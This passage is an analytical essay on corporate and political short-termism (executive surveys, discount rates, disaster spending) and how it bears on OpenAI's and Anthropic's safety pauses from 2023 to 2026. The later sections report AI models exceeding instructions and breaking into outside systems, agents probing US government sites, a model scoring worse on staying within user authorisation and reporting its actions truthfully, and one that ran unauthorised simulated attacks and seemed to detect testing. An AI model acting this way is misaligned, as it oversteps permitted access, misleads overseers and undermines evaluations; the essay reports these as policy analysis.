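But this argument counts only against detailed early rules, and other early laws could still have worked. A 2023 law could have funded a testing body and let it choose which dangers to study, starting with biological weapons and adding hacking later. Such a law would have been easy to correct, as Collingridge recommended. Abuse is harder to prevent, because the broad powers that let an agency keep up with AI also give officials more room to act arbitrarily. Courts can limit this by reviewing decisions quickly after they take effect, so that the government can stop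 a dangerous release at once but must soon justify the order.

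## Do companies, voters and governments undervalue distant costs?

Managers may neglect safety research because investors cannot see it, and officials may fail to prepare for dangerous AI because voters do not reward preparation. Both explanations assume that organisations give later costs too little weight. Economists and political scientists have tested this assumption for decades, mostly outside AI. It is hard to test because low spending on the future counts as short-termism only if the company itself would have gained from spending more.

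### What finance executives admit

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004) reports a survey of executives at 401 companies and interviews with 20 more executives. To meet a profit target, 80% of those surveyed said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value.

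The 55% figure is better evidence of short-termism than the better-known 80% figure. Cutting an advertising campaign may be sensible, but executives who delay a project at a cost to the company are knowingly making it poorer.

Graham and colleagues also described a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital costs 12%. A company acting in its shareholders' interests should accept it. Starting the project would lower this quarter's profit by 10 cents a share, and analysts were expecting a profit of $1.90 a share. The table shows how likely executives thought their companies were to go ahead.

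| Profit per share without the project | Profit per share with the project | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

Executives were 21 percentage points less likely to start the project if doing so meant missing the target. But they were least willing to start it when the company would miss its target by a wide margin anyway, so some of their reluctance must come from a general dislike of reporting lower profits.

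In the interviews, executives blamed investors for treating a small earnings miss as a sign of hidden trouble. One said that "if you see one cockroach, you immediately assume that there are hundreds". The reasoning in Stein's model is similar. One research-intensive company had a "disinvestment trigger", under which it postponed worthwhile research whenever profit was heading below the range it had promised.

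Only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and they may differ from the rest. Their answers describe what they believe they would do, and some may have repeated what they learned at business school. The survey is also old, and one source of the pressure has since weakened. Orsagh, Allen and Schacht report in *Short-Termism Revisited* that the share of companies issuing quarterly profit forecasts fell from 75% in 2003 to 29% by 2018.

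### What chief executives do before they can sell shares

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) examines actual decisions. Chief executives receive part of their pay in shares and options that they can sell or use only after these vest, some years later. An executive with a lot of pay vesting this quarter has more reason to care about this quarter's share price. Boards usually set the vesting dates years ahead, so the dates should have little to do with how good the company's opportunities are at the time.

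When an unusually large amount of a chief executive's shares vested (one standard deviation more), growth in research and capital spending fell by the equivalent of 0.2% of the company's assets a year, or about 11% of the average company's investment. In the quarter when the shares vested, companies were more likely to issue good news about future profits, and chief executives tended to sell their shares soon after the news came out.

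The investment cuts don't seem to have been part of a drive for efficiency, which might have helped the companies if chief executives normally invest too much. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of one, such as lower operating costs relative to sales, and found none. Boards are also unlikely to have timed the shares to vest when they expected investment opportunities to decline, because the result held for shares granted at least two years earlier, and few boards can predict a bad quarter that far ahead.

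Nobody outside the companies could see which projects they had cut, so the value of those projects is unknown. Still, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the survey. The effect was slightly slower growth in investment, most of which went ahead.

### Listed and private companies

If pressure from the stock market makes companies short-sighted, private companies should invest more than listed ones. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, found that they do. The researchers matched listed companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry, using accounts from 2001 to 2011 that accounting firms had supplied for their private American clients. Private companies increased their buildings, equipment and other fixed assets by 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for listed companies. Their investment also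 responded about four times as strongly to better opportunities, measured by sales growth.

The difference in responsiveness was largest where share prices react strongly to news about profits, and it vanished where they do not react at all. Short-termism would produce that pattern, unlike wastefulness among private owners, which is another possible explanation for the difference.

Two limits matter a great deal for AI companies. The accounts did not show research and development spending, and most of the matched listed companies were small. The largest tenth of listed companies responded more strongly to opportunities than the private companies did.

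Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment differences between public and private firms*, used American tax returns, which do record research spending, and reached a different result. Listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent about 50% more on research relative to their assets. Shareholder pressure over profits reduced this lead but did not remove it. An earlier version, *The Long and Short of It* (2018), found that companies moved more of their investment into research after listing and reduced their research investment after going private.

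Listed companies may do more research than private ones, but it may be less adventurous. Gao, Hsu and Li (2018), in *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, compared the two groups' patents from 1997 to 2008 and found that listed companies relied more on existing knowledge and entered new fields less often. They think shorter investment horizons are a key reason. An AI company that lists its shares might therefore spend more on research but shift the money towards improving its next product.

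### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

Drug companies have to prove that a new cancer drug works, usually by showing that patients live longer. This is quick for late-stage cancer but can take ten years or more for early-stage cancer or prevention. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2013) asked whether the wait discourages companies from doing the research. They counted about 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom live another five years, according to The Journalist's Resource. There were just over 6,000 trials for patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom live that long, and fewer than 500 for prevention.

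Early cancers might be harder to treat, or patients with deadlier ones might be more eager for new drugs. Blood cancers help separate these explanations from the effect of slow trials. In trials for leukaemia and lymphoma, regulators generally accept a change in blood cell counts as a sign that a drug works, so even trials for the less deadly forms can finish quickly. If slow trials are the obstacle, survival should have improved more for patients with those forms than for patients with other cancers of similar severity. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that it did. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, whereas for other cancers the gains were mostly among the deadliest.

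The losses appear to be large. The ASCO Post gives an estimate of 890,000 years of life lost among people diagnosed in 2003 alone.

Impatience is only one possible cause, however. A patent lasts for a fixed period, normally 20 years, and companies usually apply for it before trials begin. A three-year trial would leave about 17 years of sales without competition, and a 12-year trial about eight. Even a perfectly patient company would prefer the drug with the shorter trial. Budish and colleagues include both causes in their model, so although the missing drugs are evidence that companies avoid long projects, we can't tell from them how much short-termism is to blame.

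Some AI safety research has the same difficulty. A company can find out within weeks whether a model helps people make weapons, but it cannot test whether a method will control a far more capable model until that model exists. A reliable early sign of success, like the blood cell count, might help this research more than patient investors would.

### The returns that companies demand

A company's discount rate is the most direct measure of how it values the future. Few companies publish theirs, but managers sometimes mention it on calls with investors. In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) examined 74,000 paragraphs from such calls between 2002 and 2021. They recorded the lowest return at which each company would approve a project and the company's own estimate of its cost of capital, which is the average return its lenders and shareholders require. The lowest acceptable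 return averaged 15.7% and the cost of capital 8.4%. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit estimated its cost of capital at 9% to 9.5% but required a 15% return on projects.

In standard theory, companies should require a return equal to their cost of capital, because any project that earns more than that makes shareholders richer. The seven-point gap exaggerates the problem, because many companies leave head-office costs out of project forecasts and require a higher return to compensate. In *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment* (2025), Gormsen and Huber put the average gap at about three points. Among American companies it grew from three points in 2002 to five in 2020, mainly because capital became cheaper and companies rarely changed the return they required. Most revise it less than once in five years.

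Managers often defend a high, stable discount rate as a way to stop colleagues from spending money on pet projects. But a rate five percentage points higher cuts by almost 60% the amount a company should pay now to avoid a loss 20 years away.

Most of these companies apply one discount rate to all their projects, which particularly disadvantages safety work. A new product tends to pay off when business is good, while a precaution, like insurance, is most valuable when things go badly. In finance theory, such payoffs warrant a lower discount rate, so a company could undervalue precautions even if its rate were right for everything else.

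### Reasons to doubt that companies are short-sighted

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks the evidence contradicts the complaint that American companies are too focused on the short term. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017), he points out that critics had been making this complaint for more than 35 years. If companies had neglected good investments all that time, their profits should have suffered, but profits had remained high. Venture capital and private equity funds should also have earned very high returns from the long-term projects that listed companies had passed over, but he found little sign that they had.

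High profits are weaker evidence against short-termism than they seem, because a company that accepts only projects returning more than 15% will report excellent returns while it turns down good projects that would earn 12%. Gormsen and Huber found that companies with more market power kept their required returns higher, which would have hurt them if they had faced more competition. The argument about venture capital is harder to answer. Investors have put enormous sums into AI companies that were years away from a profit, so money is clearly available for distant rewards.

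Estimates of the cost of short-termism do not settle the question either. FCLTGlobal, which promotes long-term investing, presents a McKinsey comparison of 615 American companies. Between 2001 and 2014, the revenue of those classed as long-term grew 47% more than that of the rest. But companies that are already doing well can more easily afford to invest, so their success may have come first. Orsagh and colleagues estimate the cost at about $79 billion a year in lost earnings, which is a large sum but small compared with the roughly $2 trillion a year in profit that American companies were making by the end of the period they studied.

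Home buyers in Britain and Singapore pay for benefits that are at least a century away. They can buy a home outright or buy a lease of 99 to 999 years. Both give the same rights until the lease runs out, so the difference in price shows how much buyers value the home after that date. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (2015), Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori and Johannes Stroebel compared sales of otherwise similar homes and found that a 100-year lease cost at least 10% less than outright ownership.

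If r is the discount rate and g the yearly growth in rents, the share of a home's value that comes from rents after year T is approximately

e^(−(r − g)T)

If r − g, the discount rate minus the growth rate of rents, were 6%, rents more than 100 years away would make up only 0.25% of a property's price. For them to make up 10%, r − g has to be about 2.3%. Giglio and colleagues conclude that buyers discount such distant benefits at less than 2.6% a year, far below the rates companies use.

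Some of the price difference may reflect the trouble of renewing a lease or getting a mortgage on one. Buyers also don't have to care about the 22nd century themselves. They expect to sell to someone who will expect to sell to someone else, so today's price includes the distant value. Nobody can buy or sell the benefit of preventing a catastrophe in this way. The study therefore shows that people can take the very long term into account when they own an asset whose value depends on it, which supports Roe's emphasis on who pays.

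### Voters reward relief and ignore preparation

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared votes in American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters, county by county. They report that the president's party gained votes where the government had paid for disaster relief, but gained no detectable votes from spending on preparedness. Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

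On that estimate, spending $100 million on preparedness would save the country $1.5 billion, much of it under later presidents. The president who spent the money would gain no votes for it at the next election, but would gain votes by spending it on relief instead.

The $15 is an average and depends heavily on which disasters struck in those years, so the next dollar might achieve less. The government did not distribute the money at random, and places that prepare well may differ from others in ways the study could not measure. Preparedness budgets were also much smaller than relief budgets, so voters had less to notice.

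Voters may also have had good reasons to reward disaster relief more than prevention. Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that voters often cannot tell useful prevention from money wasted on a politician's friends. Relief is easier to judge because everyone can see the damage. If that is right, better information would help more than teaching voters to be patient. Voters can at least look at a flood wall, but few could judge whether a government's AI testing team was any good, so the political reward for funding one is likely to be even smaller.

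### What official discount rates do to a distant harm

Governments also discount the future openly when they compare a policy's costs and benefits. In 2023 the Biden administration lowered the main US discount rate for evaluating regulations to 2%. In 2025 the Trump administration restored the 2003 guidance, under which agencies calculate costs and benefits at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects what people earn on savings, and the 7% rate reflects what companies earn on investments. In the UK, the Treasury's *Green Book* sets a standard rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years and 3% for the next 45. The rate for risks to life and health starts at 1.5%.

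The table shows what a loss of $100 billion is worth today at each rate. Government rates exclude inflation, so the company averages from Gormsen and Huber appear with 2% inflation removed.

| Rate | Loss 50 years away | Loss two years away |
|---|---|---|
| US, 7% | $3 billion | $87 billion |
| US, 3% | $23 billion | $94 billion |
| UK, standard | $20 billion | $93 billion |
| UK, life and health | $50 billion | $97 billion |
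| Average company's cost of capital, 6.3% | $5 billion | $89 billion |
| Average company's required return, 13.4% | $0.2 billion | $78 billion |

The present value an American agency assigns to a harm 50 years away can differ almost sevenfold depending on which official discount rate it uses. A precaution costing $10 billion would pass at one rate and fail at the other. The 2003 guidance lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations. For a harm two years away, the highest and lowest figures in the table are only $19 billion apart, so no official rate gives a government much reason to ignore a danger it expects before the next election.

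A positive discount rate is not a mistake in itself. Economists justify it partly by saying that people in the future will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe that would leave them poorer, so the case for a 7% rate is especially weak there.

### What large companies plan for and disclose about AI

A survey by Corporate Board Member found that few boards run scenario exercises on five-year assumptions. One reason directors gave was impatient shareholders. John Ritchie, who chairs the audit committee of a technology company, mainly blamed AI itself, which he said changes too fast for longer plans to be useful. A board that stops making five-year plans for that reason is responding to uncertainty, and more patient shareholders would not change its mind. The published results don't include a sample size, so they are a rough guide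 at best.

For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched 539 annual reports and other public documents, collected in early 2026, for mentions of 24 kinds of AI risk. The documents came from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. AI models did the first sorting, and people checked the classifications. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 mentioned no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 mentioned none.

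The risks that companies did mention were mostly familiar. Of the top 100, 41% mentioned discrimination and 35% mentioned weapons and cyberattacks. Only 4% mentioned dangerous capabilities and 2% misalignment, meaning AI that acts against the goals of the people who design or use it. None mentioned the danger of companies racing each other at the expense of safety. Meta was in the sample, and its chief scientist signed the July statement about that pressure a few months later.

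Saeri and colleagues compared these results with 272 experts' judgements of how severe each risk would be and found no clear relationship. The rank correlation was −0.16, with a margin of error wide enough to allow a moderate link in either direction. The experts were judging harm between 2025 and 2030, which falls largely within an ordinary business plan, so distance in time is a poor explanation for the silence. Externalities seem a better explanation, because fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of private data all cost a company money directly, whereas the public would bear most of the harm from a race.

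A company that doesn't mention a risk may still be dealing with it, and 71 of the top 100 reported some kind of protective measure. Many of the 100 also have little to do with the gravest dangers, since a mining company, for example, can hardly prevent misalignment. The 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 are a fairer test, and 11 of them mentioned discrimination while two mentioned misalignment.

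The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither had listed its shares when Saeri and colleagues chose it in December 2025. Anthropic has since warned investors about human extinction. Companies selling shares can be sued over risks they fail to disclose, so the warning shows that Anthropic knows of the danger but not how much it would pay to reduce it.

### How far this applies to young, founder-led companies

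Most of the companies in these studies were older, had steady profits and employed professional managers. Quarterly profit targets should matter less to AI companies, and share vesting probably affects founders with secure control less than a hired chief executive. Vesting may matter more for employees. If they can all sell shares for the first time on the same date, thousands of people will have a reason to want good news just before then.

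The comparisons of listed and private companies are the hardest to apply. Asker and colleagues found the least evidence of short-termism among the very largest companies, and Feldman and colleagues found that listed companies do more research than private ones. Private companies are not necessarily patient, and in the Corporate Board Member survey, three-quarters of their chief executives included a sale, a stock market listing or a private equity deal in their long-term plans.

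Some of these results do apply to AI companies. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, technology companies were more likely than others to turn down a good project to protect a profit target. The cancer study's result depends only on a choice between projects that show results soon and projects that do not, so it can hold without listed shares or hired managers. AI companies face that choice whenever they divide computing power between a product and long-term safety research.

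AI companies' spending on data centres suggests that they will wait years for a return when the reward is large and goes to them. So the studies give some reason to expect these companies to favour quick, visible work, but little reason to think that they steeply discount all future costs and benefits. None of the studies measured how an AI company treats a harm that would fall mostly on others.

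### The records that would settle it

The best evidence would be an AI company's budgets showing what return it requires from safety work. Suppose a safety project costs $5.5 million and would save the company itself an expected $10 million in five years, through fewer lawsuits or less downtime. That is a return of 12.7% a year. The average company's capital costs it 8.4% a year, but it requires a return of 15.7%, so a company with those rates would reject the project even though the return exceeds its cost of capital.

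If the company rejected both this safety project and products with the same return, its discount rate would be too high for its own good. If it rejected only the safety project, the discount rate could not be the reason. Managers might doubt the $10 million estimate or prefer work that investors can see. The company might instead approve every safety project that pays for itself and reject those whose benefits go mostly to other people, in which case the cause would be externalities.

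Records of when managers moved staff and computing power away from safety research would also show whether the moves cluster before launches, funding rounds and the days when employees can sell shares. If the moves follow a rival's announcements instead, competition is the more likely cause. An outside auditor could make both comparisons without publishing the budgets, if the company had written down the expected benefits before each decision.

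## What AI companies did when safety concerns met release dates

AI companies keep their safety budgets private, but company statements and leaks since 2023 have revealed several decisions, most of them by OpenAI, in which safety concerns conflicted with product plans.

### The Superalignment team, 2023–24

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far smarter than themselves. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, described such superintelligence as seemingly far off but possible before the end of the decade. The team, led by Leike and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had four years to solve the main technical problems. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

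Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its four-year plan. The company said it was moving the work into its other research groups. When Leike publicly criticized OpenAI, Altman replied that the company had "a lot more to do".

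The pledge was vague enough to be hard to enforce. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and doubled its capacity every year. A fifth of those 100 units, spread evenly over four years, would give the team five units a year, which by the fourth year would be less than 1% of the company's 800 units. If the pledge instead meant a fifth of all capacity, the team would get 160 units that year. Fortune's sources said OpenAI never made clear how it would calculate the figure.

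This episode fits the short-horizon view better than any later one. The harm was perhaps seven years away, the research had no launch date, and OpenAI promised resources for the future but refused them when the team asked, as people with present bias do. Competition could also have led to the refusal, because ChatGPT's success had made chips scarce and any chip the team used was unavailable for the next product. Doubt about the forecast is a weaker explanation, since OpenAI did not say it had come to think superintelligence less likely.

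### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to complete a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in one week to meet the launch date. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but admitted that the launch had been stressful. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google.

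The tests looked for dangerous abilities that GPT-4o might already have, so competition explains why OpenAI rushed them better than a short planning horizon does. OpenAI may also have expected the tests to find little. The ratings it published that August were low for hacking, biological threats and autonomous action, and medium for persuasion.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which was due out that month, whereas OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

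OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster and that it had tested the models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation could make up for lost time, but it would have to make testing much faster. Suppose testers have a 10% chance each week of finding a particular dangerous ability. Over 26 weeks, they would have about a 94% chance of finding it. If automation let them do ten weeks' work in one, their chance in a single week would be about 65%. OpenAI did not publish a comparison showing how much its new methods helped.

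In July 2025, OpenAI did delay a model that anyone would be able to download. A few days before the planned release, Altman postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests, explaining that the company could not take the model back once it was out. AI News noted that rivals such as the Chinese company Moonshot AI were releasing strong open models at the time, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. Waiting is most valuable before an irreversible step, and this wait was short, because OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

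### OpenAI slows down in August 2026

The halts of 2026 came after AI models went beyond their instructions during tests or research, in some cases breaking into outside computer systems.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused its own staff's access to a model built for long tasks. The model had failed in ways that the usual tests before release had missed. OpenAI then used those failures to write new tests.

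On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

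Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring models more closely would add about 20% to the computing needed to run them. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and product work continued, and that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

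The concern was immediate, so taking it seriously didn't require long-range planning. The case best fits the view that safeguards now lag behind the danger, because OpenAI paused while it built protections it lacked.

Earlier forecasts also played a part. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's written safety rules, required safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model that reached the critical level. OpenAI had published the first version in 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were hypothetical, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out. Concern about a future model had become a rule, and a test result triggered that rule three years later. OpenAI's leaders could still reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversaw it.

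OpenAI released Astra to customers as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), 27 days after the warning about its hacking ability. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks".

### Anthropic's first pause

Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite course. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause, even though Anthropic, its closest rival, had just publicly declined to pause. OpenAI was therefore willing to slow down without its rivals.

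At the start of September, however, Anthropic revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, also reports that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. If the pause began soon after the incidents, it was already under way when Anthropic said it did not need one, although that statement may have been about different models.

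Neither company seems to have made its pause depend on the other's. OpenAI staff said at a conference in early August that they were slowing research, but both companies gave details only after their pauses had begun or ended.

Concern about losing staff may have mattered more than competition from rivals. Several senior safety staff, including Heidecke, had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Employees of both companies had also signed the July letter about pacing AI development. Because a company that loses researchers falls behind its rivals, competition for talent can encourage caution despite the pressure to release quickly to win customers.

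### A halt and a shelved model in September

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, or 11 days, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The company expected to have to pause again.

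The government had not forced OpenAI to stop, and Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The halt also didn't keep OpenAI from launching products. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company released two models it had already trained, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before 29 September. A company can stop training without missing its next release, because the models due out soon have largely finished training, but the following model will be late.

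On 28 September OpenAI gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the company had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it kept to what users had authorised and one of whether it truthfully reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, who had succeeded Heidecke as head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model.

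A day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to withdraw a product, OpenAI announced that it was scrapping Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He also responds to the suspicion that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its model was, arguing that the announcement was a risky way to impress investors because they had been responding badly to talk of unsafe models.

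Competition alone would have favoured releasing the model. The decision not to release it makes more sense if OpenAI had found a defect that it couldn't fix by October. OpenAI also lost less than it would have by cancelling a whole generation. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited two months at most.

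OpenAI judged the model partly by comparing it with the previous one, which had problems of its own. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the version already on sale, GPT-6 Astra, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also noted that GPT-6 Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which made the results harder to interpret. OpenAI kept selling it. Withdrawing a product that customers already use costs more than holding back an unreleased one, which may partly explain why OpenAI treated the two models differently.

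### Anthropic delays a training run in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would use the time to improve alignment and to make the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, harder to steal. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision.

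This makes it the case closest to a decision based on expected danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called the present "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" and rejected a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. But Anthropic's own incidents had happened only four months earlier, and the danger Amodei had warned of in September was at most a year away, well within the period an ordinary business plan covers.

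Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. Six weeks is still far short of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the danger.

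Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wants the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic will accept alone is therefore less than a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals did the same. Competition would tend to produce a gap like this, though Anthropic calls its 14-day wait a first experiment.

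The delay is unlikely to hold up a product soon, because a model that starts pretraining in January will not be ready for customers for some time. Accounts differ on what Anthropic stopped. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay to pretraining, whereas *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier.

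Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, 11 days after the company had raised $81 billion by listing them. In Stein's model, managers fear delays because investors may read them as a sign of hidden trouble, but Anthropic had publicly explained this delay. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had also spread over the weekend.

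The timing fits the short-horizon view's prediction that companies spend more on safety once they have raised money. Anthropic was then moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. But it had already moved product engineers in April and paused training in the summer, well before the share sale. The new money may have made the November decision easier without being the main reason for it.

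### Nine decisions compared

| Decision | Harm feared | How near it seemed | What the company did | View that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | Losing control of superintelligence | Possibly by 2030 | Promised computing power, reportedly withheld most of it, dissolved the team | Short horizons |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, May 2024 | Catastrophic misuse | At launch, but thought unlikely | Tested for about a week and launched on time | Competition |
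| OpenAI's models, April 2025 | Catastrophic misuse | At launch | Cut testing from months to days | Competition |
| OpenAI's open model, July 2025 | Misuse of a model it could not recall | At launch | Delayed it by almost four weeks | Uncertainty, before an irreversible step |
| OpenAI's August 2026 pause | Hacking and loss of control | Already present | Paused some training for two weeks, delayed Astra | Danger outrunning safeguards |
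| Anthropic's summer 2026 pause | Loss of control during tests | Already present | Paused some training for several weeks | Danger outrunning safeguards |
| OpenAI's September 2026 halt | Loss of control during research | Already present | Stopped frontier training for 11 days | Danger outrunning safeguards |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and unauthorised actions | At launch, within weeks | Cancelled the release | Danger outrunning safeguards |
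| Anthropic's November 2026 delay | Theft of the model and loss of control | Within about a year | Put off pretraining by at least six weeks | Danger outrunning safeguards, with competition limiting the delay |

### What changed after 2024

The harm had come nearer by 2026, but that cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o and o3 were days from release during testing, and OpenAI still hurried the tests. If distance in time were the main obstacle, those tests should have had plenty of support.

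Measured evidence explains more. OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 all followed a bad test result or an incident, and it resumed work after adding safeguards. In 2024 it had no comparable result to justify stopping. OpenAI may be partly responsible for that difference, because a company that tests for only a week will find fewer reasons to delay. Even so, the 2026 record supports the sceptics of forecasting on one point, that companies stopped when they caught a model misbehaving but rarely because of an estimated probability of disaster.

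There is little sign that the companies stopped because their rivals did. OpenAI acted in August just after Anthropic had said it saw no need to, and it dropped GPT-6.1 even though Anthropic could expect to gain customers. Both companies have since said that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But both slowed down without an agreement, which contradicts the strongest version of that view, that competition leaves companies no choice.

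A weaker version of the claim holds up well. The pauses lasted from 11 days to several weeks, and products kept coming out in the meantime. In the racing model, the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be, and both companies acted as if they had such a limit in mind. Freedman expected the length of any pause to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check internally that a model is aligned.

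Outside pressure grew over the same months. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

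The effects of this pressure and the evidence are hard to separate because the same incidents produced both. For OpenAI, the evidence seems to have mattered more. Lawmakers and critics kept up their pressure throughout the autumn, but the company stopped when something went wrong and started again less than two weeks later. Pressure is a more plausible explanation for Anthropic's November delay, which came soon after the protests and followed no new incident.

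Some people inside the industry wanted companies to act before anything went wrong. The commentator Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, called the summer pauses a success for the July letter but asked for the next pause to come "proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said companies needed to slow down in predictable ways that others could verify, instead of deciding case by case. He also thought they had not yet used the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

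### Companies announce pauses and staff leak haste

Most evidence from 2024 and early 2025 comes from employees and testers who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously, while most evidence from 2026 comes from the companies. Employees who talk to reporters tend to be unhappy, and companies prefer to publicise their caution, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the change in sources. If OpenAI had tested a model too quickly in 2026 and released it without trouble, the model would not appear in the table unless somebody complained.

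Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that "we can't trust [AI companies] completely" on the safety of their models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Chan is concerned that companies run models internally with safeguards switched off and publish tests that may not reflect how they use the models. If so, a company could pass its own tests before a release while taking larger risks in its research.

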